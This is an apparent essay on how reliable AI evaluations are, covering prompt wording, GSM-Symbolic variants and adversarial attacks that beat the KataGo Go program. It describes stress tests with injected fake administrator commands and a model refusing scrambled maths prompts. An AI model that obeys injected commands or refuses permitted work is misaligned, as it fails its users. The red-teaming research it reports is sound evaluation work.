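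Hua and colleagues also found that a good conventional marking program did as well as a judge on a mathematics benchmark. The program simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent. Both methods gave stable scores and nearly the same rankings, which supports their diagnosis because it shows that the problem is bad marking rather than marking by rule.

However, a model's score can stay stable while its individual answers change. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and on 27% of the questions some templates led to a right answer and others to a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, the figure was 48%. Hua and colleagues read the remaining 73% as evidence that templates hardly matter. But their results resemble those of Jordan's image classifiers, which got about the same number of images wrong, but not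 the same images. On ARC-Challenge, correctness changed on 14% of the questions. If 140 out of 1,000 questions were coin tosses under each new template and the rest never changed, the total score would have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, close to the half point that Hua and colleagues measured. So the paper gives good evidence that an average over a broad benchmark can be stable, but much weaker evidence that individual answers are.

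The marking method explains only part of the variation in scores between prompt formats. When Sclar and colleagues made single changes to a format, 24% of the changes moved accuracy by at least five points if a program checked the start of the output, compared with 11% under probability ranking. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that scores varied more when the generated text had to match the answer exactly. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with exact matching and 1.5 with ranking.

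This is surprising given Hua's result, where ranking was the unstable method for nearly the same model. One possible reason for the difference is that Seleznyov's prompts contained two worked examples, which showed the model what form an answer should take. Neither method is always stable.

Seleznyov and colleagues also compared ways of making models less sensitive to format. The best was batch calibration, which corrects for a model's general preference for one label. Suppose a format makes a model give "yes" an average probability of 0.8, although only half of the right answers are "yes". If the model gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3 on one question, the raw answer is "yes", but 0.7 is below the average for "yes", so the corrected answer is "no". Batch calibration reduced the spread significantly in six of the eight models. This suggests that formats often change scores by shifting the model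 towards one label, as may have happened in the stereotype task. The correction backfires when one label really is much more common, and its performance fell more than that of the other methods when the researchers made 90% of the right answers the same.

Fine-tuning on a variety of formats raised accuracy a lot but reduced the spread across formats in only one of eight models.

When a language model is used as a judge, its verdicts also depend on its prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared five wordings of judging instructions and found that none consistently agreed best with human ratings. Hua and colleagues got almost the same results from two different judges, and their human annotators mostly agreed with the judge. But checking whether a short answer matches a known correct one is easy, whereas a judge of essays or research quality has no answer key.

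### Asking for exactly eight words

One way around the dispute is to choose a task where correctness is a matter of counting. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models to answer 100 simple questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and a program counted the words. The wording of the length requirement was the only thing that varied. These are some of the results for 11 models, with three attempts per question:

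| Instruction | Answers with the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.2% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 27.9% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% |

All five people who read the first two instructions took both to require exactly N words. The models' scores still differed by 12 points between the two, and neither ambiguity nor a marking program that missed synonyms can explain the difference.

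The negative phrasing does not fully explain the effect. In a separate comparison of nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the "avoid" wording. When the task was to produce data in JSON, a strict format, the "avoid" wording did best, with 20.6% against 13.1%.

The models' ranking also changed. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first with the plain instruction to fifth with "Use no word count except N", while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Of the pairs of models with a clear order under both wordings, 24.1% swapped places.

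This is the best evidence that wording can matter in recent models even when the marking is beyond dispute, but the set-up probably exaggerates the practical problem. Few people would write "Use no word count except N". The researchers also switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning, which would have let it count the words in a draft and correct it. A task that allows no error also magnifies small differences in output. When Zhan and colleagues accepted anything from 8 to 12 words, the six models they compared scored 89.4% with the plain wording and 80.6% with the "avoid" wording.

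### Small and large effects in newer models

On familiar tests, changing the prompt format lowers the strongest recent models' scores far less than it lowered LLaMA-2's. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the American law school admission test with no extra prompt, with an instruction to act as an expert, and with a constrained format. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. A statistical test confirmed that the differences between prompts were smaller than two points in every comparison for these two models, but could not confirm this for the small models, whose lower scores varied more.

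*Brittlebench* (2026) is less reassuring. It concludes that frontier models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller open-weight ones. Typing errors alone cost Claude Opus 4.5 roughly 2% on MMLU, and the variation was enough to reorder leaderboards. Two per cent is tiny compared with 76 points, but the leading models on a mature benchmark are often no further apart than that. (Typing errors are also a harsher change than swapping a colon for a space.)

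These findings are easier to reconcile at the level of single questions. If a model gets a question right under a share p of all reasonable wordings, its result on that question has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)) across wordings, which is 0.5 when p is one half but only 0.14 when p is 0.98. The result therefore varies little when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. The law test shows that GPT-5 is stable on questions that are easy for it, but not that it is stable in general.

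*A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) found this pattern when models calculated the flow of power through a small electrical network. GPT-3.5 Turbo was badly wrong in at least 90% of cases whatever the format. Among stronger models, the same change of format raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error by 73% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 13%.

A larger study supports the same conclusion, though part of its result is arithmetic. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions, wrote ten variants of each, and had a language model grade the answers of a single model, Qwen-plus, to all 132,000 prompts. Instructions with higher average grades had less variation across their variants, and a straight-line fit accounted for 70% of the variance. They call this a scaling law, but one bad failure both lowers an instruction's average and increases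 its variation. If ten versions of an instruction score 90 and the eleventh scores 0, the mean drops from 90 to 82 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 27. Some variants also added irrelevant background or were deliberately vague, so a worse answer was sometimes reasonable given the prompt.

Open-ended tasks have no such ceiling, and the wording of the prompt matters a good deal. In *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel a model's writing is, the correlation between model rankings under two wordings of the same prompt ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Mistral Large 4 scored 5.16 with the standard prompt and as much as 7.97 with a paraphrase. The effect also depends on what the evaluator measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) found that the choice of prompt accounted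 for 36% of the variance in how original the outputs were, but only 4% in how many ideas they contained.

Sensitivity to prompt format now seems to be mainly a problem on tasks that a model can do only some of the time, and on tasks without a single right answer. Unfortunately, evaluators of frontier models are most interested in emerging abilities, which models show only some of the time. A swing of tens of points from layout alone would be surprising in a current model on an ordinary multiple-choice test with decent marking, but that may not hold for a new test of a difficult skill.

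### Stable answers that change with the wording

Evaluators who repeat a test to see whether they can trust the result won't detect a dependence on wording. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics for 127 genes and asked for the 20 most likely to be real findings. In one version of this task, each model chose the same 20 genes on all ten runs, but none of Claude's 20 were in the reference answer.

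Riasat then compared two wordings that she describes as semantically similar. GPT-5.2's two lists had 17 of the 20 genes in common, Gemini 3's had only three, and Claude's were identical. However, the two prompts set slightly different tasks. In one, the model had to weigh the size of each gene's effect together with its statistical significance. In the other, it had to go mainly by size and use significance only to break ties. A model that followed both instructions could well produce two different lists, and Claude's identical lists might even mean that it failed to respond to the change. The experiment shows that repeatable answers can be wrong, but it is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

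*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that look at images of a robot at work and rate its progress on an instruction. Ten repeated calls with the same instruction gave ratings with an average standard deviation of 0.09. Paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the same images gave an average standard deviation of 0.52, nearly six times as much. An evaluator who checked only the repeated calls would have thought the ratings were almost exact.

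*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) proposes a measure called paraphrase consistency to separate the two kinds of variation. The evaluator writes k paraphrases of a prompt and runs each at temperature zero to remove sampling randomness. The consistency is the share of the k answers that agree with the most common one. If seven out of ten paraphrases produce "Paris", the consistency is 0.7. Because the measure needs no answer key, it can be used on real prompts, but it can't distinguish a model that is consistently right from one that is consistently wrong.

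*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluation, recommends that researchers publish at least the exact template, the sampling settings, the item order, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining the variants' scores. It treats format sensitivity in safety tests as a concern that still needs testing, because the evidence comes from capability benchmarks.

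## Arithmetic problems with changed names, numbers and sentences

Researchers can change the question itself as well as its layout, for instance by giving a school arithmetic problem new names and numbers. Someone who understands the problem should be able to solve the new version too, so a model that fails on it may only have memorised the original. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of this kind, suggested that language models can't really reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. Most of its evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Its most dramatic result, that adding an irrelevant sentence often made models answer wrongly, holds up better, though ambiguous questions may explain much of it.

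### Turning a school problem into a template

The problems came from GSM8K, a popular set of over 8,000 grade-school word problems. In one, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube held 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls.

The researchers, most of whom worked at Apple, replaced the name, the relative and the numbers with variables. Each of the first three toy counts could be anything from 5 to about 100, the number of balls anything from 85 to about 200, and the total anything from 100 to about 500, provided that the sum came out right. Here is the original with two versions that this template can generate:

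| | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and relative | Sophie, nephew | Maya, cousin | Ines, brother |
| Building blocks | 31 | 23 | 64 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 41 | 17 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 12 | 38 |
| Total with the balls | 62 | 166 | 250 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 90 | 131 |

They wrote templates for 100 problems and generated 50 versions of each, which gave them 50 tests of 100 questions. They ran 25 models on these tests, with eight worked examples in every prompt.

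They also made the problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, so 60 minutes cost $31. An extra clause cuts the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. Another gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which makes it $18. (*LPDS* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses the basic templates, describes such clauses as irrelevant, but they clearly aren't.)

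A separate set of problems, GSM-NoOp, added a sentence that should make no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

These are some of the average scores, in per cent:

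| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Names mattered less than numbers. Gemma 2 9B scored 88.6% when only the names changed and 83.1% when only the numbers did.

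### How much of the variation is chance

Gemma's best and worst scores over the 50 tests were more than 12 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought this was notable, since only names and numbers had changed. But the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that chance would produce about as much variation. If a model gets each of 100 questions right with probability p, independently, its score has a standard deviation of √(100p(1 − p)) points. For Gemma's average of 79.1%, that is 4.1 points, and its actual standard deviation was 3.0. The best and worst of 50 scores with a standard deviation of 3.0 would typically be about 13 points apart.

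Gemma was still unstable on many problems. A problem that it always solved or always failed, whatever the numbers, would add nothing to the variance of its score. A problem that it solves with probability p adds p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. Gemma's variance was about 9, so it must have solved some versions and failed others for at least 36 of the 100 problems. It therefore solved every version of at most 64 problems, although its average was 79%. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives at most 86 problems, compared with an average of 95%. These limits are approximate, because 50 tests give only an estimate of the variance. Still, they show that changing the numbers weakens a claim that a model is reliable more than a claim about its average score.

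Chance also affects the comparison with the original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that the drop was statistically significant for most models, but their test treated the original score as exact, although a score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The analysis in ICLR Blogposts allowed for this error and found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful because the original table gives Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B the same scores and standard deviations on the new versions as their instruction-tuned counterparts, which suggests a copying error.

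That analysis had no data on individual questions, so it could not compare each problem with its own versions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models and did so. They assumed that a model's chance p of solving a version of problem t follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = uₜ + βv,

where uₜ is how easy the problem is for that model, and v is 0 for the original and 1 for a generated version. A negative β means that the model does worse on new versions. Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop, before any correction for running 20 tests. The other twelve may have got slightly worse too. There is only one original of each problem, so generating more versions would hardly make the comparison more precise.

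### Harder arithmetic or memorised answers

The new versions were also harder. The template for Sophie's toys can't generate the original problem, because the original total of 62 and the original 14 balls are both below the template's minimums. ICLR Blogposts proposed smaller ranges and estimated how often two models would get all the sums in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the estimate was 86.6% with the smaller ranges and 82.1% with the template's. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost across all the problems. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

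Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation, because the models could do such sums almost perfectly. Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of the calculations right in its GSM8K answers and 98.3% right in its answers to the new versions. If a solution takes four calculations, this difference lowers the chance of getting them all right from 95.7% to 93.4%. So arithmetic might explain about two of the eight points that Gemma lost.

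Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in the new versions tend to be larger than in the originals. To correct for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. The sum is 5.1 for Sophie's problem and 6.3 and 7.0 for the two versions above. When they included this sum in their statistical model, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight cases.

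They then changed the worked examples in the prompt to look for other causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer, so its main weakness was probably arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, the drop appeared only with the standard GSM8K examples, and large numbers didn't explain it. The only explanation the researchers found was that these two models had learned patterns from their training data, though they acknowledge that a general sensitivity to format could produce the same result. The evidence for memorisation is therefore decent for a couple of small models and weak for the rest.

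The longer problems don't provide better evidence. Each extra clause usually adds another calculation that can go wrong, so scores would fall even if a model always knew which calculations to do. Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the growing variation between tests as a sign that pattern matching had become harder. Chance alone would produce some growth, since scores vary most when p is near one half. For Gemma, it would raise the variation from 3.6 points on the shortest problems to 4.9 on the longest. The actual rise, from 2.4 to 6.0, was nearly three times as large. Chance therefore explains only part of the rise, and the scores don't show that pattern matching caused the rest.

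### Irrelevant sentences

The effect of irrelevant sentences is far too large to be due to chance. Every model did significantly worse when ICLR Blogposts repeated the comparison, and Phi-3-mini lost 65.7 points. Showing Llama 3 8B eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the irrelevant sentence, hardly helped, but doing the same for the much weaker Gemma 2B raised its score from 4.7% to 48.3%, perhaps because it copied their steps.

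Apple never released the questions, so it is harder to settle whether these sentences really were irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 gave each of 945 problems an extra sentence that was meant to be irrelevant, and the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged that only 117 of the added sentences were truly irrelevant. On those problems, the models lost at most two points, which was not statistically significant. The tests included the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, so newer models can't fully explain the small drop.

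The suggested explanation is that models reasonably treat any fact mentioned in a question as relevant. This seems right for some questions, but the filter was strict. It removed a remark that bags of the same kind held 8 kilos each last season, which few people would use to calculate this season's total. A language model that filters out whatever might confuse a solver may also filter out whatever confuses language models. Claude Opus 4.6 applied a looser standard and kept about 36% of the sentences, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. This only partly answers the objection, because Claude Opus 4.6 is also a language model.

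Ambiguity doesn't explain every error from 2024 either. One problem gave the current prices of some school supplies, mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now. OpenAI's o1-preview used last year's prices and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

Two other studies suggest that the kind of distraction matters more than the amount. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models became less accurate, and reasoned for longer, when the distracting text was more similar to the question. Longer distractions did not lead to longer reasoning. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) used logic puzzles that always took a chain of four deductions to solve, and added unnecessary rules. Most of the open-weight models performed well with 32 extra rules. Two reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored 100% with 128 extra rules, while a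 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% with 64.

### The same 100 problems in 2026

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, used the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic but kept their original numbers, so harder arithmetic can't explain a drop in accuracy. However, memorised answers would still be correct, so the study can't detect them.

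She changed the problems in seven ways, each at five levels. Six of the changes don't change the right answer: paraphrases, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding, and instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should refuse or point out the flaw.

A language model wrote 5,673 candidate questions, and 4,473 of them passed a series of validity checks:

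- A structural check confirmed that the quantities needed for the answer were still there.
- For paraphrases, typing errors, irrelevant sentences and padding, a language model checked that the new text still implied the original.
- A language model acting as judge checked that paraphrases and typing errors had kept the meaning, and that added material was irrelevant, inessential or a genuine conflict, as intended.
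- For the seventh kind, a judge confirmed that nobody could answer the question.

For most kinds of change, Golsefid set the level by measuring how much of the text had changed. If she asked for a level 3 change and got a level 2 change, the question counted as level 2. But the amount of changed text is a poor measure of difficulty, because a thorough paraphrase may be easy to follow and a single misleading word can make a problem hard.

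Her main measure, Stability, gives more weight to questions that changed more. If a model gets a question right after a change of 0.1 and another wrong after a change of 0.4, its accuracy is 50%, but its Stability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. These are the results in per cent, with ordinary accuracy in the top row:

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
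| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Formatting | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Padding | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |
| Unanswerable question | 69.5 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 76.8 |

GPT-4o mini appears in both studies. An irrelevant sentence cost it 41 points in 2024, and irrelevant sentences cost it about 21 here. So distraction seems to be a real weakness of this model, even with sentences that passed a check for relevance. The reasoning model o4-mini lost about one point, whereas its predecessor o1-mini had lost 27. The sentences, the prompts and the way of scoring all differ between the studies, so these comparisons are rough. (Golsefid attributes the 65-point drop of 2024 to added clauses in general,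 but it came from the irrelevant sentences.)

She also reports a Collapse Point, the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged problems. With irrelevant sentences, GPT-4o mini collapsed at level 1 and the other three models never did. With conflicting instructions, all four collapsed at some level. At the highest level, these instructions imitate commands from an administrator. A model that obeys them may not have failed at arithmetic, because the same user appears to have sent both the problem and the command.

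The models flagged 92–95% of the unanswerable questions that lacked essential information. Of those that rested on an impossible premise, Phi-4-mini flagged 47% and the other three models only 7–8%. The prompt included an instruction to return a final number, which probably encouraged the models to calculate something, but they still flagged missing information. Golsefid put the impossible premises at level 5, where o4-mini's overall accuracy is 65%, compared with 98% on unchanged problems. The impossible premises are the main reason for this drop, and heavier rewording contributes little.

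### Harder problems and newer models

All four of Golsefid's models were well behind the frontier by August 2026. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They kept the mathematics the same but scrambled the text in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling every word backwards or alternating the words of two problems. They explained in the prompt how to undo the scrambling.

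GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled the scrambled prompts well. Claude refused many of them, so its results are weak evidence about its mathematical ability. Some open-weight models did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%. But unscrambling takes extra tokens, and the researchers marked an answer wrong if it reached the 32,000-token limit, so some models may have run out of tokens before they could solve the problem.

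Golikov and colleagues also gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models did worse on it than when it was the only problem in the prompt. The prompts contained no scrambled text or misleading additions, so the earlier problems and the models' own work on them seem to have been the distraction.

### What a generator has to guarantee

A score on a fixed list estimates how well a model does on that list. A score on generated versions estimates how well it does on a kind of problem, including versions that nobody has seen yet. The generator defines that kind, so its templates matter as much as the number of versions. If there are T templates with V versions each, the standard error of the average score is

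√(B/T + W/(TV)),

where B is the variance between templates in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance between versions of one template. Gemma 2 9B's results imply that B is about 0.076 and W about 0.089. With 100 templates and one version of each, the standard error is 4.1 points. With 50 versions of each it is 2.8, and with 200 templates and only one version of each it would be 2.9. Writing another 100 templates would therefore help almost as much as generating 4,900 more versions of the old ones.

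Every version must also have one correct answer, which the generator must supply. *VAR-MATH* (2025), which turns competition problems into templates, gives each variable a range that makes sense in context and has people derive and verify the formula for the answer. *EngTrace* (2025), a generator of engineering problems, redraws its values until the situation is physically possible and generates the question and solution together. If the generator adds a sentence, someone has to check that a careful reader would ignore it. People are better judges of this than a language model, which may share the weaknesses of the models being tested.

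Whether the new versions must be as hard as the originals depends on the claim. If a researcher wants to estimate average performance on a kind of problem, the versions can differ in difficulty as long as the mix resembles the problems that the claim is about. In EngTrace, new values can even change which equation applies. But if the researcher wants to conclude from a drop in performance that a model had memorised the originals, the new versions must be equally hard. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that the original values satisfied each template's conditions, such as adding up to the right total. The example with Sophie's toys shows that they should have checked the ranges too. LPDS kept those ranges, so its versions probably lean towards larger numbers as well.

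A model can get a question right and an altered version wrong even if the alteration made the question no harder. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changes the names or the number formats in 677 GSM8K problems and counts a "flip" when a model gets the original right and the new version wrong. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each version right, independently of the other. On average, it will flip on 9% of the pairs and get only the new version right on another 9%, so its overall accuracy will not change. Researchers need both counts to tell whether the changes lower accuracy or the model is just inconsistent.

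Anyone with the generator can still train a model for a generated test by producing endless practice questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added clause, made from separate templates. The model got slightly better at new problems with one added clause but worse at problems with two, so practice on one family of problems can raise the score on that family without improving performance on a closely related one. A generator also draws its values at random, so a model with a very high score may still have rare failures that a determined opponent could find, as happened to a superhuman Go program.

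## A superhuman Go program that lost to a weak opponent

KataGo is an openly available program that plays the board game Go far better than any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that loses to amateurs but won 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting. The opponent won by steering KataGo into a rare kind of position that KataGo misjudges.

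Researchers have known since about 2014 that image classifiers have a similar weakness. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and picks a label based on whether the total is positive. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 0.01 typically moves the total by about 0.1, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights by the same amount moves it by 10. Real classifiers are more complicated, but this is why testing with random noise can miss a weakness that an attacker finds easily.

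The Go attack is harder to carry out because the attacker can't edit KataGo's input directly and can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

### Training an opponent against one program

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

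KataGo combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that tries out possible continuations. The number of positions it examines per move, called visits, largely determines how well it plays. Wang and colleagues estimate that the best network of mid-2022 was about as good as a weak professional without search, and superhuman above 128 visits.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, which required running the network on arbitrary positions but not seeing its weights.

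The attacker started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full program, so it first played an early version of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version, and eventually played the latest one with more and more search.

The first attacker used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo's latest network played without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and after that this attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it exposed a more serious weakness.

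### Groups that form a loop

The second attacker usually falls far behind early on. It places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds the group with a connected loop of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. KataGo could often have saved the loop with a move that a player with only a few months' experience might find. But its network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

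David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts the empty points around a loop more than once and so greatly overestimates how safe the group is. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the loop by changing the colour of one stone in a real position, which broke the loop but changed the score by at most one point and left the best move the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The loop therefore seems to trigger the error, though this doesn't confirm Wu's explanation of how.

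More search made the attack less effective but did not stop it:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are uncertain by more than ten points either way. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so even this partial protection is impractical for most users. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move every time.

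The attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 public games on a Go server it ranked at about the level of a beginner. No single rating can describe both these results and its wins against KataGo. On the Elo scale, which converts a difference in rating into a chance of winning, its 97.3% win rate against KataGo would place it about 620 points above KataGo, but its losses to novices would place it far below.

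People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 out of 15 games against the strongest program available on the same server, without computer help. He also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win. People who understood the idea could apply it more widely than the program that discovered it. Other players have since used loops to beat several other leading Go programs, while the trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

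### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-picked positions with loops. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 400 games against a repaired network that used search. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slightly different loop to win 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. Its win rate against the old network fell from 97% to 56%.

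Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. The table shows the win rates of the cyclic attackers, with the compute behind each attacker as a share of the compute behind its target:

| Go program | Attacker wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before repairs | 97% | not given | 10% |
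| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | not given | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Hardened over nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | not given | 78% | 467% |

The share in the top row is 10% rather than 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's compute. The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't show that the repairs made KataGo worse, because each network faced a different attacker and a conference deadline cut short the first attacker's training.

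The December 2023 network also had a weakness that didn't involve loops. Another attacker got it to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. The attack worked in 91% of games at 512 visits, but less often with more search.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times. The final program beat all earlier attackers in most games. A new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions still won 81% of games at 512 visits, with about 5% of the program's compute. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder. But the hardened program seems to have become weaker at ordinary Go, because the 2022 network beat it in 66% of games.

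The third defence tested whether the vulnerability came from the network's design. Leading Go programs used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the program was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. The original attacker, with no further training, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won far more often. The retrained attacker had used far more compute in total than its target, but most of that went into its earlier training against KataGo.

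Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself never meets an opponent that exploits its blind spots. They report that *ResTNet* (2024), which combines convolution with a transformer, is stronger and more robust than a similar convolutional network but still misjudges some loops.

These experiments also show how a fixed safety test can mislead. An evaluator who kept testing only against the original attacker would have concluded that Wu had repaired KataGo by May 2023. No published account from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers.

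### What the attack refuted

KataGo is still superhuman against people and programs that play normal, strong Go, and none of the attacks lowers its results in those games. But the experiments refuted the claim that it is superhuman against every opponent, and Pelrine's wins refuted the weaker claim that it would beat every person.

KataGo's defeat was surprising because such a weak player beat it by exploiting mistakes that a novice would avoid. A loss to a sufficiently stronger program would have been expected, since perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go.

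The difference between the two claims is the difference between an average and a minimum. If an opponent π turns up with probability μ(π) and KataGo beats it with probability V(π), then

average-case performance = Σ μ(π)V(π), and worst-case performance = min V(π).

Suppose KataGo beats ordinary opponents 99.9% of the time and the attacker 2.7% of the time. If one opponent in 10,000 uses the attack, KataGo's average win rate falls by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Its worst-case win rate is at most 2.7%, however rare such opponents are. A claim that the system is reliable against people who want it to fail depends on the worst-case win rate.

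Very strong average performance, even in a competitive game, is not enough to make the difference between the two numbers small. The difference was large for KataGo even though its training consists of millions of games against an opponent that is trying to win. Go programs could be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so the result doesn't show how large the difference is in other systems.

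Tseng and colleagues propose a more realistic way to measure worst-case performance, by the least compute needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games. A successful attack sets an upper limit on that compute, but a failed attack, like other failed capability tests, sets no limit.

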